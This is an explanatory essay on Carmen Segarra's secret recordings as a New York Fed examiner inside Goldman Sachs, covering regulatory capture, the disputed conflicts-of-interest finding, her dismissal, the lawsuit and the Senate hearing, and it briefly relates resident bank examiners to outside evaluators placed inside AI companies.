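# Carmen Segarra's New York Fed recordings and what they imply for inspectors inside AI companies

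## What was the New York Fed meant to do inside Goldman Sachs, and why did it hire Carmen Segarra?

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) hired Carmen Segarra, an American lawyer, as a bank examiner in October 2011, placed her inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her in May 2012. While she worked there, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The newsroom ProPublica published extracts in September 2014, alongside This American Life's radio documentary *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. People still cite the case because outsiders almost never hear bank supervisors at work, and because it bears on whether an overseer who sits inside a firm every day can stay independent of it. The same question has applied to AI companies since 2026, when they began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. The AI company Anthropic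 has likened this arrangement to resident bank examiners.

### Supervision from inside the bank

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Board has the authority to supervise large banking groups and delegates the daily work to the Reserve Bank in each group's district. The New York Fed does this work for Goldman Sachs.

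Regulators write rules that apply to every bank, while supervisors watch particular banks, check that they obey the rules, look for practices that are unsafe even if no rule forbids them, and press the banks to fix problems. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by six New York Fed staff, is the fullest public description of how the New York Fed does this. According to the paper, the bank remains responsible for identifying and managing its risks, and the supervisor makes sure it has strong processes for doing so. This explains why an examiner might spend months on what can look like a clerical matter, such as whether a bank has a proper written policy.

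In 2011 the examiners responsible for the largest banks worked inside those banks, where they had desks and telephones. This American Life reported that at some banks they had half a floor to themselves. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, these teams spent roughly 90 percent of their hours on site over the decade before 2014. The purpose of this on-site supervision was to give examiners ready access to senior managers and the bank's internal systems.

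It also suited a continuous style of examination. A small bank gets one full examination a year, which shows its condition on a single date. At a large bank, the team meets managers all year round, with or without an agenda, and reads the reports the bank produces for its executives and directors. Examiners often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. If something looks wrong, the team can open a formal examination. The team sends the bank a letter asking for information, sets out the scope in a memo, records its conclusions in further memos, presents them to the bank at a closing meeting and delivers a written report. Supervisory staff and their managers review the work at each stage.

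Formal examinations are the smaller part of an examiner's job. In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms worked hours equal to about 189 full-time staff. Examinations of single firms took up 25 of these, while routine monitoring and miscellaneous other work, which are counted together, took up 113. Examiners must therefore have learned most of what they knew about a bank in ordinary meetings, and the bank must have formed most of its impression of them there too.

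The New York Fed has two powers to back up the meetings. It can demand information, and in a statement issued when the recordings appeared, the New York Fed (2014) pointed out that the law requires the firms it supervises to hand over any document it asks for. It can also issue findings, which are examiners' formal conclusions and can oblige the bank to correct a fault. The consequences range from an informal "supervisory observation" to a public cease-and-desist order. But an examiner does not issue a finding alone. The New York Fed describes a multi-step review that involves the examiner's team, its lead supervisor, other New York Fed officials and the Board of Governors, and says this is because its decisions have large effects and must be defensible. The review also gives many people a chance to soften a conclusion before the bank sees it.

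Nearly all of this happens in secret. The law bars supervisory staff from disclosing what they learn or decide about a bank, which bankers and officials call confidential supervisory information. According to ProPublica, the rule exists because news that a bank is under scrutiny could alarm its customers and start a run on it. But the rule also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a supervisor who found nothing from one who found something and let it drop. Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman and a central figure in the recordings, cited the rule and Segarra's lawsuit when he declined to give reporters his side.

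### David Beim's report

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests or adopts the outlook of the firms it oversees. Marketplace's *Avoiding the ‘regulatory capture’ trap* (2014) describes it as companies having too much influence over the people who are supposed to be watching them. It can happen without bribery. David Beim, who wrote the New York Fed's own study of the problem, told ProPublica that it can begin with the ordinary wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day.

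Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former investment banker. The New York Fed had hired him in 1997 to study its examinations, and he advised it to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and to monitor them continuously instead of relying on one examination at the end of the year. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked him back to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming.

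Dudley gave Beim a team of eight senior staff members and unlimited access, on the condition that the results stay secret. "Nothing was off limits," Beim told ProPublica. The team interviewed dozens of employees and produced a 27-page report. Beim kept it as a draft, partly to protect its secrecy and partly because he expected Dudley to ask for changes.

Beim concluded that the greatest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's own culture. Some of the staff he interviewed thought that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Managers decided by consensus, and compromises made through layers of review tended to weaken the language of a conclusion and reduce what the New York Fed asked of the bank. Examiners who specialised in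 a type of risk often felt that the "relationship" teams, who dealt with one bank permanently, tried to control access to it.

Beim later told ProPublica that officials had noticed risk building up in the financial system before the crisis and had sat through long presentations about it. He said none of the meetings ended with a decision to do anything.

A footnote in the report quotes a New York Fed supervisor: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim told This American Life that the supervisor was describing himself and his own team. Beim said that senior officers asked him to remove the footnote but gave no argument for removing it, and that he refused.

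The report's evidence comes from interviews, and Beim wrote only that "a number of people believe" deference had occurred. One man's account of three weeks does not establish how quickly examiners in general come to accept a bank's view. But the criticism is harder to discount than it would be from a witness with a grievance against the New York Fed. It came from employees criticising their own institution in a document they had every reason to think would stay private, and senior colleagues were on the team that collected it.

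Beim urged the New York Fed to hire "out-of-the-box thinkers", expert examiners who would ask difficult questions and challenge the prevailing view, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities". He thought senior managers would also have to tell their staff repeatedly that they had a duty to speak up, and that annual evaluations should score employees on their "willingness to contradict me".

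Dudley thanked Beim for the report, and Beim says he never heard from him about it again. The New York Fed says it built the recommendations into a reform of supervision that began in 2011. The report became public that same year, more or less by accident, when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress to investigate the causes of the crisis, released it among hundreds of other documents. This surprised Beim and officials at the New York Fed, but the press hardly noticed.

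### The 2011 reorganisation

By then Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave the Federal Reserve more firms to supervise and more authority over the largest ones. The New York Fed's supervision staff grew to a peak of about 750 at the end of 2011. Sarah Dahlgren, who had taken charge of the group that January, reorganized it.

Under the old system, "relationship managers" sat inside each bank, and risk specialists went from bank to bank. When a relationship team needed an expert in a field such as credit or legal compliance, it called one in for a particular examination. The reorganisation moved many of these experts into the banks long term. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their working time on a single firm rose from under 5 percent to more than 30 percent. The risk specialists now ran their own examinations,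 working beside the relationship teams that had until recently controlled the process.

Those colleagues had a new title, business-line specialist, and were to focus on how the bank made its money. *A New Era of Bank Supervision* (Dahlgren, 2011) presented this as a role the New York Fed had just created, whereas ProPublica describes it as a new name for the relationship managers. Both accounts are partly right. The attention to revenue and strategy was a real change, but many of the people were the same and had been at the bank before the specialists arrived.

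Each risk specialist also began reporting to both the head of their own risk department and the senior supervisory officer, who led the New York Fed's whole team at the bank and dealt with the bank's chief executive and directors. The business-line specialists reported only to the senior supervisory officer.

The reform followed Beim's advice by bringing in experts and giving them a permanent place, but Dahlgren's explanation of it started from a different diagnosis. In a speech to New York bankers eleven days after Segarra joined, Dahlgren said that supervisors before the crisis had tested the banks' controls without learning enough about their business, and that the answer was more engagement with directors and senior management. The speech did not mention deference, or examiners who were afraid of their bosses. The audience may explain that, since few supervisors would tell a room of bankers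 that their own staff had been too soft. Dahlgren had also told Bloomberg, as HousingWire reported, that part of the purpose was "changing a mindset internally". Still, the reform put more examiners in closer contact with the banks when the New York Fed already had a report on how close contact had affected some of them.

### Segarra, Kim and Silva

Segarra was the kind of recruit Beim had described. She had worked for more than 13 years in compliance, helping banks to satisfy laws and rules, at employers including Citigroup, MBNA and Société Générale. She had degrees from Harvard, Cornell and Columbia. Former colleagues and her own recordings confirm that she was direct, and sometimes blunt. She had never been an examiner, as the New York Fed later stressed.

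On Segarra's first day, her supervisor told her, "You're going to Goldman," and she remembers thinking "uh-oh". Goldman was then perhaps the most controversial bank in the country. The year before, it had agreed to pay more than half a billion dollars to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission charge that it had misled investors, and its executives had faced hostile questions in Congress.

The supervisor was Johnathon Kim, who managed Segarra and other legal and compliance specialists at several banks. He had done Segarra's job before her. Her other superior was Silva, the senior supervisory officer at Goldman. Silva was a lawyer who had joined the New York Fed as a law clerk in 1992 and become chief of staff to Timothy Geithner, its president before Dudley. Like Segarra, he had never worked as an examiner, and leading the Goldman team was his first post in supervision. He knew what Beim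 had found because he had helped with the study.

Segarra later disputed that Silva had any authority over her work. Her complaint, as the judge summarised it in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), describes Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, as managers of the relationship with Goldman who "improperly held themselves out" as her supervisors. The published accounts of the reorganisation contradict her on this, since they describe risk specialists as answering to both the senior official on site and their own department. But according to ProPublica, the complaint also alleges that Kim admitted to her that the New York Fed had never clearly explained how the two groups' roles differed. An examiner in her position could reasonably have been unsure whose judgment prevailed if Kim accepted a conclusion and Silva did not.

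Soon after Segarra arrived, Kim assigned her to examine Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest and the bank's part in several transactions that had caught regulators' attention. The standard he gave her was SR 08-08, a 2008 letter in which the Board of Governors' staff called on every firm the Federal Reserve supervised to have an effective programme for managing compliance risk.

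## What do the recordings show?

### What Segarra taped, and why

Segarra began recording about two months into the job. She told This American Life that three incidents led her to start. First, a senior Goldman compliance officer said in a meeting that certain consumer laws did not apply to clients who were wealthy enough. When she told the other examiners she wanted to follow up, a New York Fed colleague answered, "you didn't hear that". Then, in December 2011, a business-line specialist asked her to change her minutes of a meeting with Goldman executives, and she refused. The same day, Silva called her in for what he described as mentoring. By her account, he told her that credibility at the New York Fed depended on perceptions as opposed to reality, that it took its quietest employees most seriously, and that her colleagues would shun her if she did not understand this.

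Segarra bought a tiny recorder from a spy shop, put it on her key chain and recorded important meetings. The incidents that made her start recording are not on tape. The evidence for them is her memory and her notes, although another person who was present confirmed the first one to the reporters. In one of the earliest recordings, she repeats Silva's remark to Kim. This shows that the remark troubled her soon afterwards, but it cannot prove that Silva used those words.

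Segarra says the 46 hours are everything she recorded, and the reporters listened to all of it. She did not tape some key meetings. She approved the extracts before the broadcast, though the reporters say she never refused one they wanted. The programme edited the extracts for pacing and clarity. Only she knew she was recording, so she could choose her words with a later listener in mind. Two New York Fed officials went to the programme's office to hear the extracts, but the New York Fed declined to comment on them. Kim did not respond to the reporters. According to ProPublica, neither did three of the four business-line specialists they approached, and the fourth declined to comment. The extracts are good evidence of what people said on particular occasions, but much weaker evidence of how often they talked that way.

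### The Santander deal

At 3:54 p.m. on Friday 6 January 2012, a senior Goldman official emailed the New York Fed's team about a fast-moving deal with Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank. Segarra thought this odd because Goldman hardly ever wrote to the examiners about a single deal, and the day was a major holiday in Spain. The deal closed that Sunday.

European regulators were then demanding that banks hold more capital, which absorbs losses. The more assets a bank has on its books, the more capital it needs, so it can meet the requirement by raising capital or shedding assets. Santander shed assets by transferring some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then give them back. Santander then needed less capital and could announce that it had reached the required ratio six months early, although the deal had not given it any more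 capital. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million and thought Goldman might make hundreds of millions more by trading on the shares. Another New York Fed employee compared the arrangement to "getting paid to watch a briefcase".

Silva accepted that the deal appeared legal, but he called it "window dressing" and asked senior people at Goldman why the bank should do it. He told his team that they answered by explaining why the bank could do it. Segarra thought "should" was too fuzzy a question for an examiner. She was more interested in whether Goldman had checked the backgrounds of the parties, as anti-money-laundering rules require.

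The day before the team was due to question Goldman, Silva told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in". The general counsel did not want him "getting the Fed to assert powers it doesn't have". The recordings do not make clear exactly what the objection was, but senior officials evidently believed they could not block a deal just because they disliked it.

Segarra had meanwhile found a clause in the agreement that seemed to require Goldman to notify the New York Fed and obtain a "no objection". Silva knew he had never given one. At a meeting to prepare for the questioning, he described the deal as "legal but shady", said he wanted to keep Goldman nervous, and asked to raise the clause himself. He did not tell the team about the general counsel's warning.

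The examiners questioned the Goldman executives for more than an hour before Silva raised the clause. By then an executive had said that the clause was there for Goldman's benefit and did not require the bank to get approval. Silva introduced his question as a way "to button up one point" and asked, "Sounds like that dropped out at some point, or?" He said nothing more about it at that meeting.

The general counsel's warning explains some of this restraint, since the New York Fed may have had no power to stop the deal. It does not explain why the question was so mild, because Silva needed no additional power to ask why the agreement referred to an approval he had not given. The missing approval did not endanger Goldman or the financial system, so the stakes were modest. But if the deal had gone wrong, the paperwork would have suggested that the New York Fed had agreed to it.

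When the team was back on its own floor, a New York Fed lawyer praised Goldman's "thoroughness", although the bank still owed the team information. An examiner worried that the team would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. He suggested telling the bank not to mistake the team's "inquisitiveness" for criticism. Segarra thought he was afraid of Goldman and had no reason to be, because the law requires a bank to hand over what the New York Fed asks for.

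That seems a little unfair to him. A power to demand documents helps only when examiners know what to ask for, and this team knew about the deal because Goldman had emailed them. Examiners therefore have good reason to encourage banks to volunteer information. But almost any criticism might make a bank less forthcoming, so examiners could use the same reasoning to justify never criticising it.

In late January the team discussed sending Goldman a letter that would express concern without requiring the bank to do anything. One official said the only downside was that Goldman might ignore it. Segarra pointed out that if Goldman had skipped the money-laundering checks, the team could do more than write a letter, but according to ProPublica the group ignored her. Silva thought they had already achieved something. He said senior executives had apologised to him for the way the New York Fed learned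 of the deal, and he had "fussed at 'em pretty good". The recordings do not show whether the team sent the letter. Goldman and Santander would not discuss the deal in detail, so it is impossible to tell whether Silva was right that Goldman would think twice about the next one.

### Kim's advice on tone and consensus

Segarra by then openly disagreed with the business-line specialists, who thought better of Goldman's compliance than she did. On 6 January she complained to Kim that they would not listen to her evidence, and said management needed to deal with them. Kim told her to be patient and bite her tongue, and not to expect help from the top.

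Three days later she met the legal and compliance specialists who worked at other banks, and they had similar complaints. One said it had been a struggle to know "who really has the final say about recommendations". Dahlgren stopped by a meeting of these specialists in early January and, in a clip ProPublica published, acknowledged a problem at JPMorgan. Segarra's personality cannot have been the only cause of the friction at Goldman if specialists at other banks had similar trouble.

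On 21 February, about an hour into their weekly meeting, Kim turned to Segarra's conduct. He praised her for identifying problems and working out what to do about them, and said he was "never questioning" her knowledge or her assessments. The problem, he said, was that colleagues thought she had sharp elbows and was "breaking eggs". He told her she needed to become humbler and more "relational", and quickly. She asked who had complained, but he would not say. When she asked whether she might lose her job, he said he did not want to "even get there".

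Some of Kim's advice conflicted with Beim's warning about consensus. He asked Segarra to be less "conclusory" and told her that if she used the word "definitely", she should have "a consensus view of definitely, not only your own".

Beim wrote that consensus usually leads to better decisions, and his report does not require examiners to be abrasive. Kim could reasonably ask Segarra to let colleagues finish their sentences. His advice about "definitely" is harder to defend, because it tied the strength of a conclusion to how many people shared it, when it should depend on the evidence.

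The recordings also support part of the complaint about Segarra. She cuts people off, including her bosses, and often complains about her colleagues. In one extract she says Goldman is behind its peers "by a lot" in setting up its international compliance. But the reporters heard nothing they considered unprofessional. A former New York Fed colleague told them that her questions were sometimes embarrassingly direct but all needed asking, and three people from her earlier jobs spoke well of her.

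Segarra's February conversation with Kim helps both sides. Kim had heard complaints about Segarra's manner nearly three months before the argument over her finding came to a head, so the New York Fed did not invent them afterwards to justify dismissing her. But Kim, the manager responsible for her work, did not object in February to her assessments, which her superiors criticized in May.

### Goldman's conflicts of interest

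That argument concerned conflicts of interest, which arise when a bank has a reason to favour itself or someone else over the client it is advising. In 2011 Goldman advised the energy company El Paso, for a fee of $20 million, on its $21.1 billion sale to another energy company, Kinder Morgan. Goldman also owned 19.1 percent of Kinder Morgan, a stake worth about $4 billion, so it stood to gain if El Paso sold itself cheaply. The Goldman banker advising El Paso owned $340,000 of Kinder Morgan stock, which Goldman did not disclose.

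These figures come from a New York Times article that Gross (2013), a lawyer for the New York Fed, later filed in court. According to the article, Goldman had told El Paso about its own stake, and El Paso hired a second bank for independent advice. A Delaware judge still rebuked Goldman in February 2012, but he let the sale go ahead.

The standard Segarra applied, SR 08-08, is more demanding for large banks than for small ones. Banking groups with $50 billion or more in assets "should generally" have a firm-wide compliance programme, and the letter lists conflicts of interest among the areas where large firms need one. The programme should set out how the firm identifies, measures, monitors and reports its risks. It should be based on written policies, some for every employee and others for particular lines of business. The letter does not define when a set of documents is too weak to count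 as a policy, which was the central point in dispute.

Segarra had to establish whether Goldman had a comprehensive, firm-wide policy on 1 November 2011. She has records of at least 15 meetings on the subject, and Silva or Kim attended most of them. According to the minutes of a December meeting, a Goldman executive said there was "no one policy per se" and probably more than one document. Segarra wrote in her notes that Silva was distressed afterwards by how Goldman was handling conflicts.

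Segarra asked Goldman for every division's conflict-of-interest policy. She says it took months and two requests to get them, and they arrived in March. Two of the bank's six divisions had had no policy on the date in question, and a third had an incomplete one. The other three had complete policies, which Segarra judged inadequate. In April she asked Gwen Libstag, the executive in charge of managing conflicts at Goldman, whether the bank had a definition of a conflict of interest, and Libstag said no.

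That month the legal and compliance specialists from the different banks met to vet one another's conclusions. According to Segarra and another examiner who was there, the specialists agreed that Goldman's policies were inadequate. Her amended complaint dates the team's decision to 21 March.

This evidence strongly supports the conclusion that Goldman's policies fell short of SR 08-08, but not the claim that Goldman had no policies. ProPublica's *NY Fed Fired Examiner Who Took on Goldman* (2013) describes a "patchwork of policies" that Segarra found insufficient. But in May 2012 she wrote to her superiors that Goldman had no conflicts policy, "not firmwide, and not for any divisions", and probably never had. She already had complete policies from three divisions. Perhaps she meant that none of them was good enough to count as a conflicts policy, but her wording was easy for critics to attack.

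Segarra wrote that email because a colleague had told her Silva was changing his mind. At a team meeting she missed because she was ill, Silva was considering telling Goldman it had no conflicts policy, but a business-line specialist objected that there was one on the bank's website. Silva checked and found a section on conflicts in Goldman's Code of Conduct. On 13 May he wrote to Segarra that this raised "serious questions in my mind as to your judgment". He and Kim both told her the vetting was not finished.

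The section was a few general paragraphs. ProPublica showed the code to two people who had examined banks for legal and compliance risk, and both said it would not qualify as the policy the guidance called for. Silva had also cited a report by Goldman's Business Standards Committee. Gross argued in court that the code and the report together supplied the two levels of policy that SR 08-08 recommends. The report summarises policies for particular divisions, but it is largely a programme of improvements. According to its implementation chapter, Goldman would have to write new documents and revise existing ones. Silva did not claim that Goldman met the standard, and in the same email he wrote that examiners should point out where its policy needed improving.

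Silva was also under pressure from above. He had taken Segarra's finding to the Operating Committee, a Federal Reserve group that oversees the largest banks, and by his account learned of the published documents only afterwards. ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reported that Dudley later told the Senate the committee had reviewed and overturned the finding. The Washington Times (2014) quoted Dudley as describing the outcome as a "lack of willingness to agree" with her.

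Goldman told the reporters that it had "long had a comprehensive approach" to conflicts, and quoted Silva's email as proof that Segarra was wrong. It did not answer when they asked directly whether it had a firm-wide policy in the period she examined, although it had earlier told ProPublica that it had the required policy. It also said that she had applied to work there three times without success. Segarra remembers four interviews and says she had applied to most of the big Wall Street banks.

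### The meeting of 15 May

Two days after Silva's email, his deputy called Segarra to Silva's office. She went back to her desk on a pretext and switched on the recorder. The sound is muddy, and ProPublica gives two versions of Silva's opening words. Its article quotes him as saying "You have to come off the view" that Goldman had no kind of conflicts policy, but the caption to its audio clip says "We have to". "You" sounds like an instruction to Segarra, while "we" sounds like advice about a position they shared.

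Over the next 40 minutes Silva was willing to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and must "dramatically improve" it, or that the policy was "miserable", but he would not say that the bank had no policy. He did not ask her to approve Goldman's arrangements. He told her that the New York Fed's lawyers had decided it was wrong to say there was no policy, and that the team was losing credibility by repeating it. He brought up the Santander deal, which he had insisted was fraudulent, and said nobody had taken him seriously as a result. Now he feared losing "this entire case" over her "fixation" on whether a policy existed.

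Segarra replied that she had been writing compliance policies for banks since she left law school in 1998, and that what Goldman had given her did not meet the guidance. Goldman had proper policies in other areas, so it knew what one should contain. She offered to take anyone who disagreed through the evidence, or to submit her conclusion, which her superiors could then overrule.

Silva accepted neither offer and asked at least seven times why she had to say there was no policy. The recording does not show why he wanted her agreement when he could have overruled her, and nobody outside the New York Fed knows. Segarra suspects that her bosses did not want a formal record of her conclusion, which might have embarrassed them if Goldman had got into trouble later. Silva may also have simply hoped to persuade her.

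After more than half an hour, Segarra gave way. According to the transcription in *The Ray Rice video last week; today, the ear-opening audio from inside* (Pathe, 2014), she told Silva, "I can say it's a poor policy." Almost at once she added that, "between you and me and these four walls", there was no way it was a policy. She was willing to say what he wanted, but told him that "professionally I cannot agree". Silva said he did not want to make her say something she did not believe, and thanked her for coming in.

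With either wording, the New York Fed would have been telling Goldman to write a better policy, so the effect on the bank might have been much the same. Silva had a sensible reason to prefer the milder one, since Goldman could rebut "no policy" by pointing to its website but would have found "a very poor policy" harder to answer. But his wording was also a compromise that weakened an examiner's conclusion before the bank had seen it, which is what Beim had warned about. Segarra's offer to be overruled would have let the New York Fed adopt Silva's wording and still keep a record of her dissent.

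### The dismissal

On 23 May Silva called Segarra into a conference room and dismissed her. In that conversation, which she also recorded, he told her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment "for everyone else's".

When the story came out in 2014, the New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds", not because she had raised concerns about any institution. It said that senior members of the team had taken her concerns seriously and passed them up the line, but that the facts did not support her. It added that she had demanded $7 million to settle her legal claim. A few days later, Dudley said that he stood completely behind the supervision staff and that they were working "completely in the public interest", according to Bloomberg's *Is the New York Fed a Pushover for Big Banks?* (2014).

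Gross had already made the fuller version of this defence to the court. He asked why, if Silva and Kim had wanted to protect Goldman, they let Segarra pursue the matter for six months, and why Silva took her finding to a committee of the Federal Reserve. This is a good argument against the claim that they planned to shield the bank from the start. It is weaker against the possibility that they supported her until her conclusion met resistance higher up, and then wanted her to drop it.

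The New York Fed's explanation of Segarra's firing is also closer to her own than it first appears. She had given the Fed other grounds for complaint, since her manner had annoyed people for months and her email had overstated her case. But when she was fired, the performance problem Silva named was that she put her own judgment above her colleagues'. The clearest example of that was her refusal, eight days earlier, to change her mind about Goldman.

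## Was it regulatory capture, and what did the courts, Congress and later reviews find?

### The rival explanations

Calling this case regulatory capture can mean that officials went easy on a bank because they hoped to work for one, or because they had come to see matters as the bank did. The leniency could also have had another cause, such as the officials' caution about their legal powers or a falling-out between Segarra and her managers.

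If career hopes caused the leniency, the officials with the best prospects at banks should have been the most lenient. None of the clips ProPublica published is about anyone's prospects at a bank. Silva later moved to the industry, but he joined GE Capital, which he had not supervised. Beim argued that the chance of an offer from any bank is enough to affect how an official behaves. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because most capable supervisors in New York have such a chance. Segarra had one too, and she had applied to Goldman.

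A shared outlook should be strongest among the people with the longest contact with the bank. This was roughly true at Goldman, where the business-line specialists thought better of the bank's compliance than Segarra did, while specialists posted to other banks agreed with her. The examiner who worried that Goldman would mistake "inquisitiveness" for criticism also fits this pattern. But Silva called Goldman's deal shady and wanted to keep the bank nervous. The Operating Committee, which rejected Segarra's finding, also drew on people from across the Federal Reserve who did not work inside Goldman, though they depended on what the New York Fed told them. The Board of Governors was about to review whether the committee received enough information.

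If legal caution were the explanation, officials would be tough until a lawyer objected, then retreat to a position they could defend. That describes Silva well on both the Santander deal and the conflicts finding. It does not explain why Kim wanted a consensus before Segarra used the word "definitely", since no legal power was at stake.

An ordinary dispute between an employee and her managers would explain the early complaints about Segarra's manner, but not the similar friction at other banks.

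The recordings best fit an institution in which an examiner deferred to the team, the team to its senior officer, and the senior officer to the lawyers and the committee. A bank can benefit from this even if nobody is trying to please it, because a criticism has to survive every layer. Daily contact with Goldman probably added to the effect, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### The lawsuit

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013. The next day Gross asked the court to keep parts of her complaint out of the public file. Her only federal claim relied on a whistleblower statute for bank employees and bank supervisors, which Congress passed in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. It bars a Reserve Bank from dismissing an employee for giving a banking agency or the Attorney General information about a "possible violation of any law or regulation". It also protects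 employees who report gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority or serious dangers to public health or safety.

In *Opinion and Order* (2014), district judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case before either side had presented evidence. The New York Fed had argued that Segarra would lose even if all her allegations were true, so Abrams assumed they were true and considered only whether the statute would protect her. The ruling is therefore not a finding for or against Segarra's account.

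Segarra said the New York Fed had fired her for concluding that Goldman fell short of SR 08-08, the Fed's 2008 letter on compliance, and for refusing to change that conclusion. Judge Abrams held that the statute did not cover the refusal, because it protects an employee who "provided information" and refusing to alter information does not provide any. A request to alter a finding could still be persuasive evidence of why an employer fired an employee, but only if the employee had first disclosed something the statute covers.

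The case therefore depended on whether SR 08-08 was a "law or regulation". Abrams pointed out that Congress names "policies", "interpretations" or "guidance" separately from regulations elsewhere in the same part of the US Code. She inferred that Congress would have named them here too if it had wanted to include them. A federal appeals court had read the same phrase narrowly in 1994, in a case where a regulator had tried to remove a bank director for breaching a policy statement.

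She then asked, as courts do, whether the letter created new obligations, whether the agency had first put it out for public comment, and whether it appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations. SR 08-08, which sets out what banks "should" do but never what they "must" do, failed all three tests.

Segarra replied that the Fed treated SR 08-08 as binding in practice, since it had cited the letter in enforcement orders against large banks, including one against Goldman in September 2011. Abrams read the orders and found that they required compliance plans consistent with the letter but described it as guidance. She accepted that there might be policy reasons to protect examiners more broadly, but she saw no clear limit to that protection. She asked whether it would cover an employee who reported that a bank had ignored a speech by a Fed governor.

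This leaves examiners with little protection. Much of their work is comparing a bank's practices with guidance, and under Abrams's reading, an examiner who reports only that a bank fell short of guidance has not reported a violation of law or regulation.

Segarra might have avoided the problem by wording her complaint differently. She listed more than fifteen laws and regulations that Goldman had allegedly broken, but never alleged that the New York Fed fired her for reporting those breaches. Her lawyer made that claim only at the hearing. Abrams refused to accept a new version of the complaint, which still gave SR 08-08 as the reason for the firing.

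Judge Abrams also had a connection with Goldman through her husband, a partner at a large law firm who was advising the bank. She told both sides about this the day before the hearing and offered to consider stepping aside, but Segarra's lawyer twice declined. A week after the hearing, which had gone badly for Segarra, the lawyer asked for more details about the husband's work. Abrams refused, calling the request an apparent attempt at "judge-shopping".

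Abrams expressly took no view on whether Goldman had complied with SR 08-08. She also left Segarra free to bring her state-law claims, such as wrongful termination, in state court.

The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in September 2015. Its opinion in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) concerns only whether Segarra could sue Silva, Koh and Kim personally. To do so, she had to show that they were working on behalf of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The judges called that argument, not her whole case, "frankly quite silly". They dealt with her main claim in a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), agreeing in a few lines that she had failed to state a claim. They did not discuss whether guidance counts as regulation, so only the district judge gave a reasoned answer to that question in her case. The case ended before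 Silva or Kim had to testify.

### The Senate hearing

A Senate subcommittee questioned Dudley in public at a hearing on regulatory capture on 21 November 2014. According to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), he objected that the public had heard about ten minutes of a 46-hour record and that he had been unable to listen to the rest. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that ten minutes of calling examiners off would be a problem even if the New York Fed did its job the rest of the time.

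Dudley also gave new details about the Santander deal. He said the New York Fed's lawyers had judged it legal, the Bank of Spain had not objected, and supervisors had thought the possible damage to Goldman's reputation was too small to threaten the bank. He said the New York Fed had then made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had never approved the deal, and show that it was not claiming such approval for other deals. If this is right, the supervisors went further than Silva's mild question about the clause and had the paperwork corrected.

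Warren then asked whether anyone had warned the European Banking Authority, whose capital standard she said the deal was meant to evade. Dudley said he did not know, but pointed out that the deal was public.

Warren and Dudley disagreed most sharply about what a supervisor is for. Warren wanted a "cop on the beat" who looks for illegal and unsafe conduct. Dudley said he thought of the job as "more like a fire warden", who makes sure that a bank is run well enough not to burn down. If his staff saw illegal conduct, he would refer it to the enforcement authorities, but he did not think his staff could check every transaction. On that view, supervisors had little reason to pursue the Santander deal, since it might make the Spanish bank's capital ratio look better but would not endanger Goldman.

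Dudley asked the senators to judge supervision by the strength of the banks. In his written statement, *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) noted that the banks in the Fed's stress tests had more than doubled their best-quality capital since 2009, adding $500 billion. But new capital rules and stress tests contributed a lot to this large increase, and it does not show whether examiners inside a bank were willing to challenge its managers.

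Beim told the senators that the recordings illustrated his 2009 findings "in technicolor". He did not doubt Dudley's good intentions but thought the changes had not gone far enough. Dudley argued that the Fed's committees prevented capture because no person or Reserve Bank could make an important decision alone. Beim disagreed, saying the Fed needed more independent thinkers, not more vetting. When Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back for a public follow-up, Dudley said only that he would think about it.

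Robert Hockett, a law professor at Cornell, worked part-time at the New York Fed from 2011 to 2012, overlapping with Segarra. In his written evidence in *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Hockett (2014) said he had never encountered the pressure she described. The New York Fed had even published a plan of his that the banking industry hated, which was to use eminent domain, the government's power to force the sale of property, to help homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth.

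But colleagues had told him that senior officials would often ask for a report and then send it back, asking for its harsher conclusions to be "toned down". The writer would agree, but make clear that the new version was no longer their honest opinion. Some superiors then became quietly hostile, and the writer lost heart or left.

This closely resembles the meeting of 15 May, which makes it the best evidence that Segarra's experience was not unique. But it is hearsay from unnamed people. Hockett did not work in supervision, and he told the senators that he tended to befriend the contrarians, who were most likely to have such stories. He recommended interviewing "the other Carmen Segarras" to find out how common the problem was.

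Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, asked whether a regulator should be able to stop a bank from doing something legal merely because the regulator dislikes it. He thought capture was unavoidable when rules are so complicated that regulators and bankers need each other's knowledge, and he wanted Congress to take bank supervision away from the Fed. His question is fair to ask about Silva's initial objection to the Santander deal, which the New York Fed's own lawyers considered legal.

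### Segarra's book

Segarra's 2018 memoir of her seven months at the New York Fed, *Noncompliant*, gives her view of meetings that the broadcast covered briefly or not at all. Readers can check some of it against the published extracts and the more than fifty pages of handwritten notes and minutes that she attached to her complaint. The notes are useful because she wrote them before the book, but they also give only her account. Where her memory is the only source, the book shows how she understood events but does not establish what her colleagues meant.

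### Evidence from beyond Goldman

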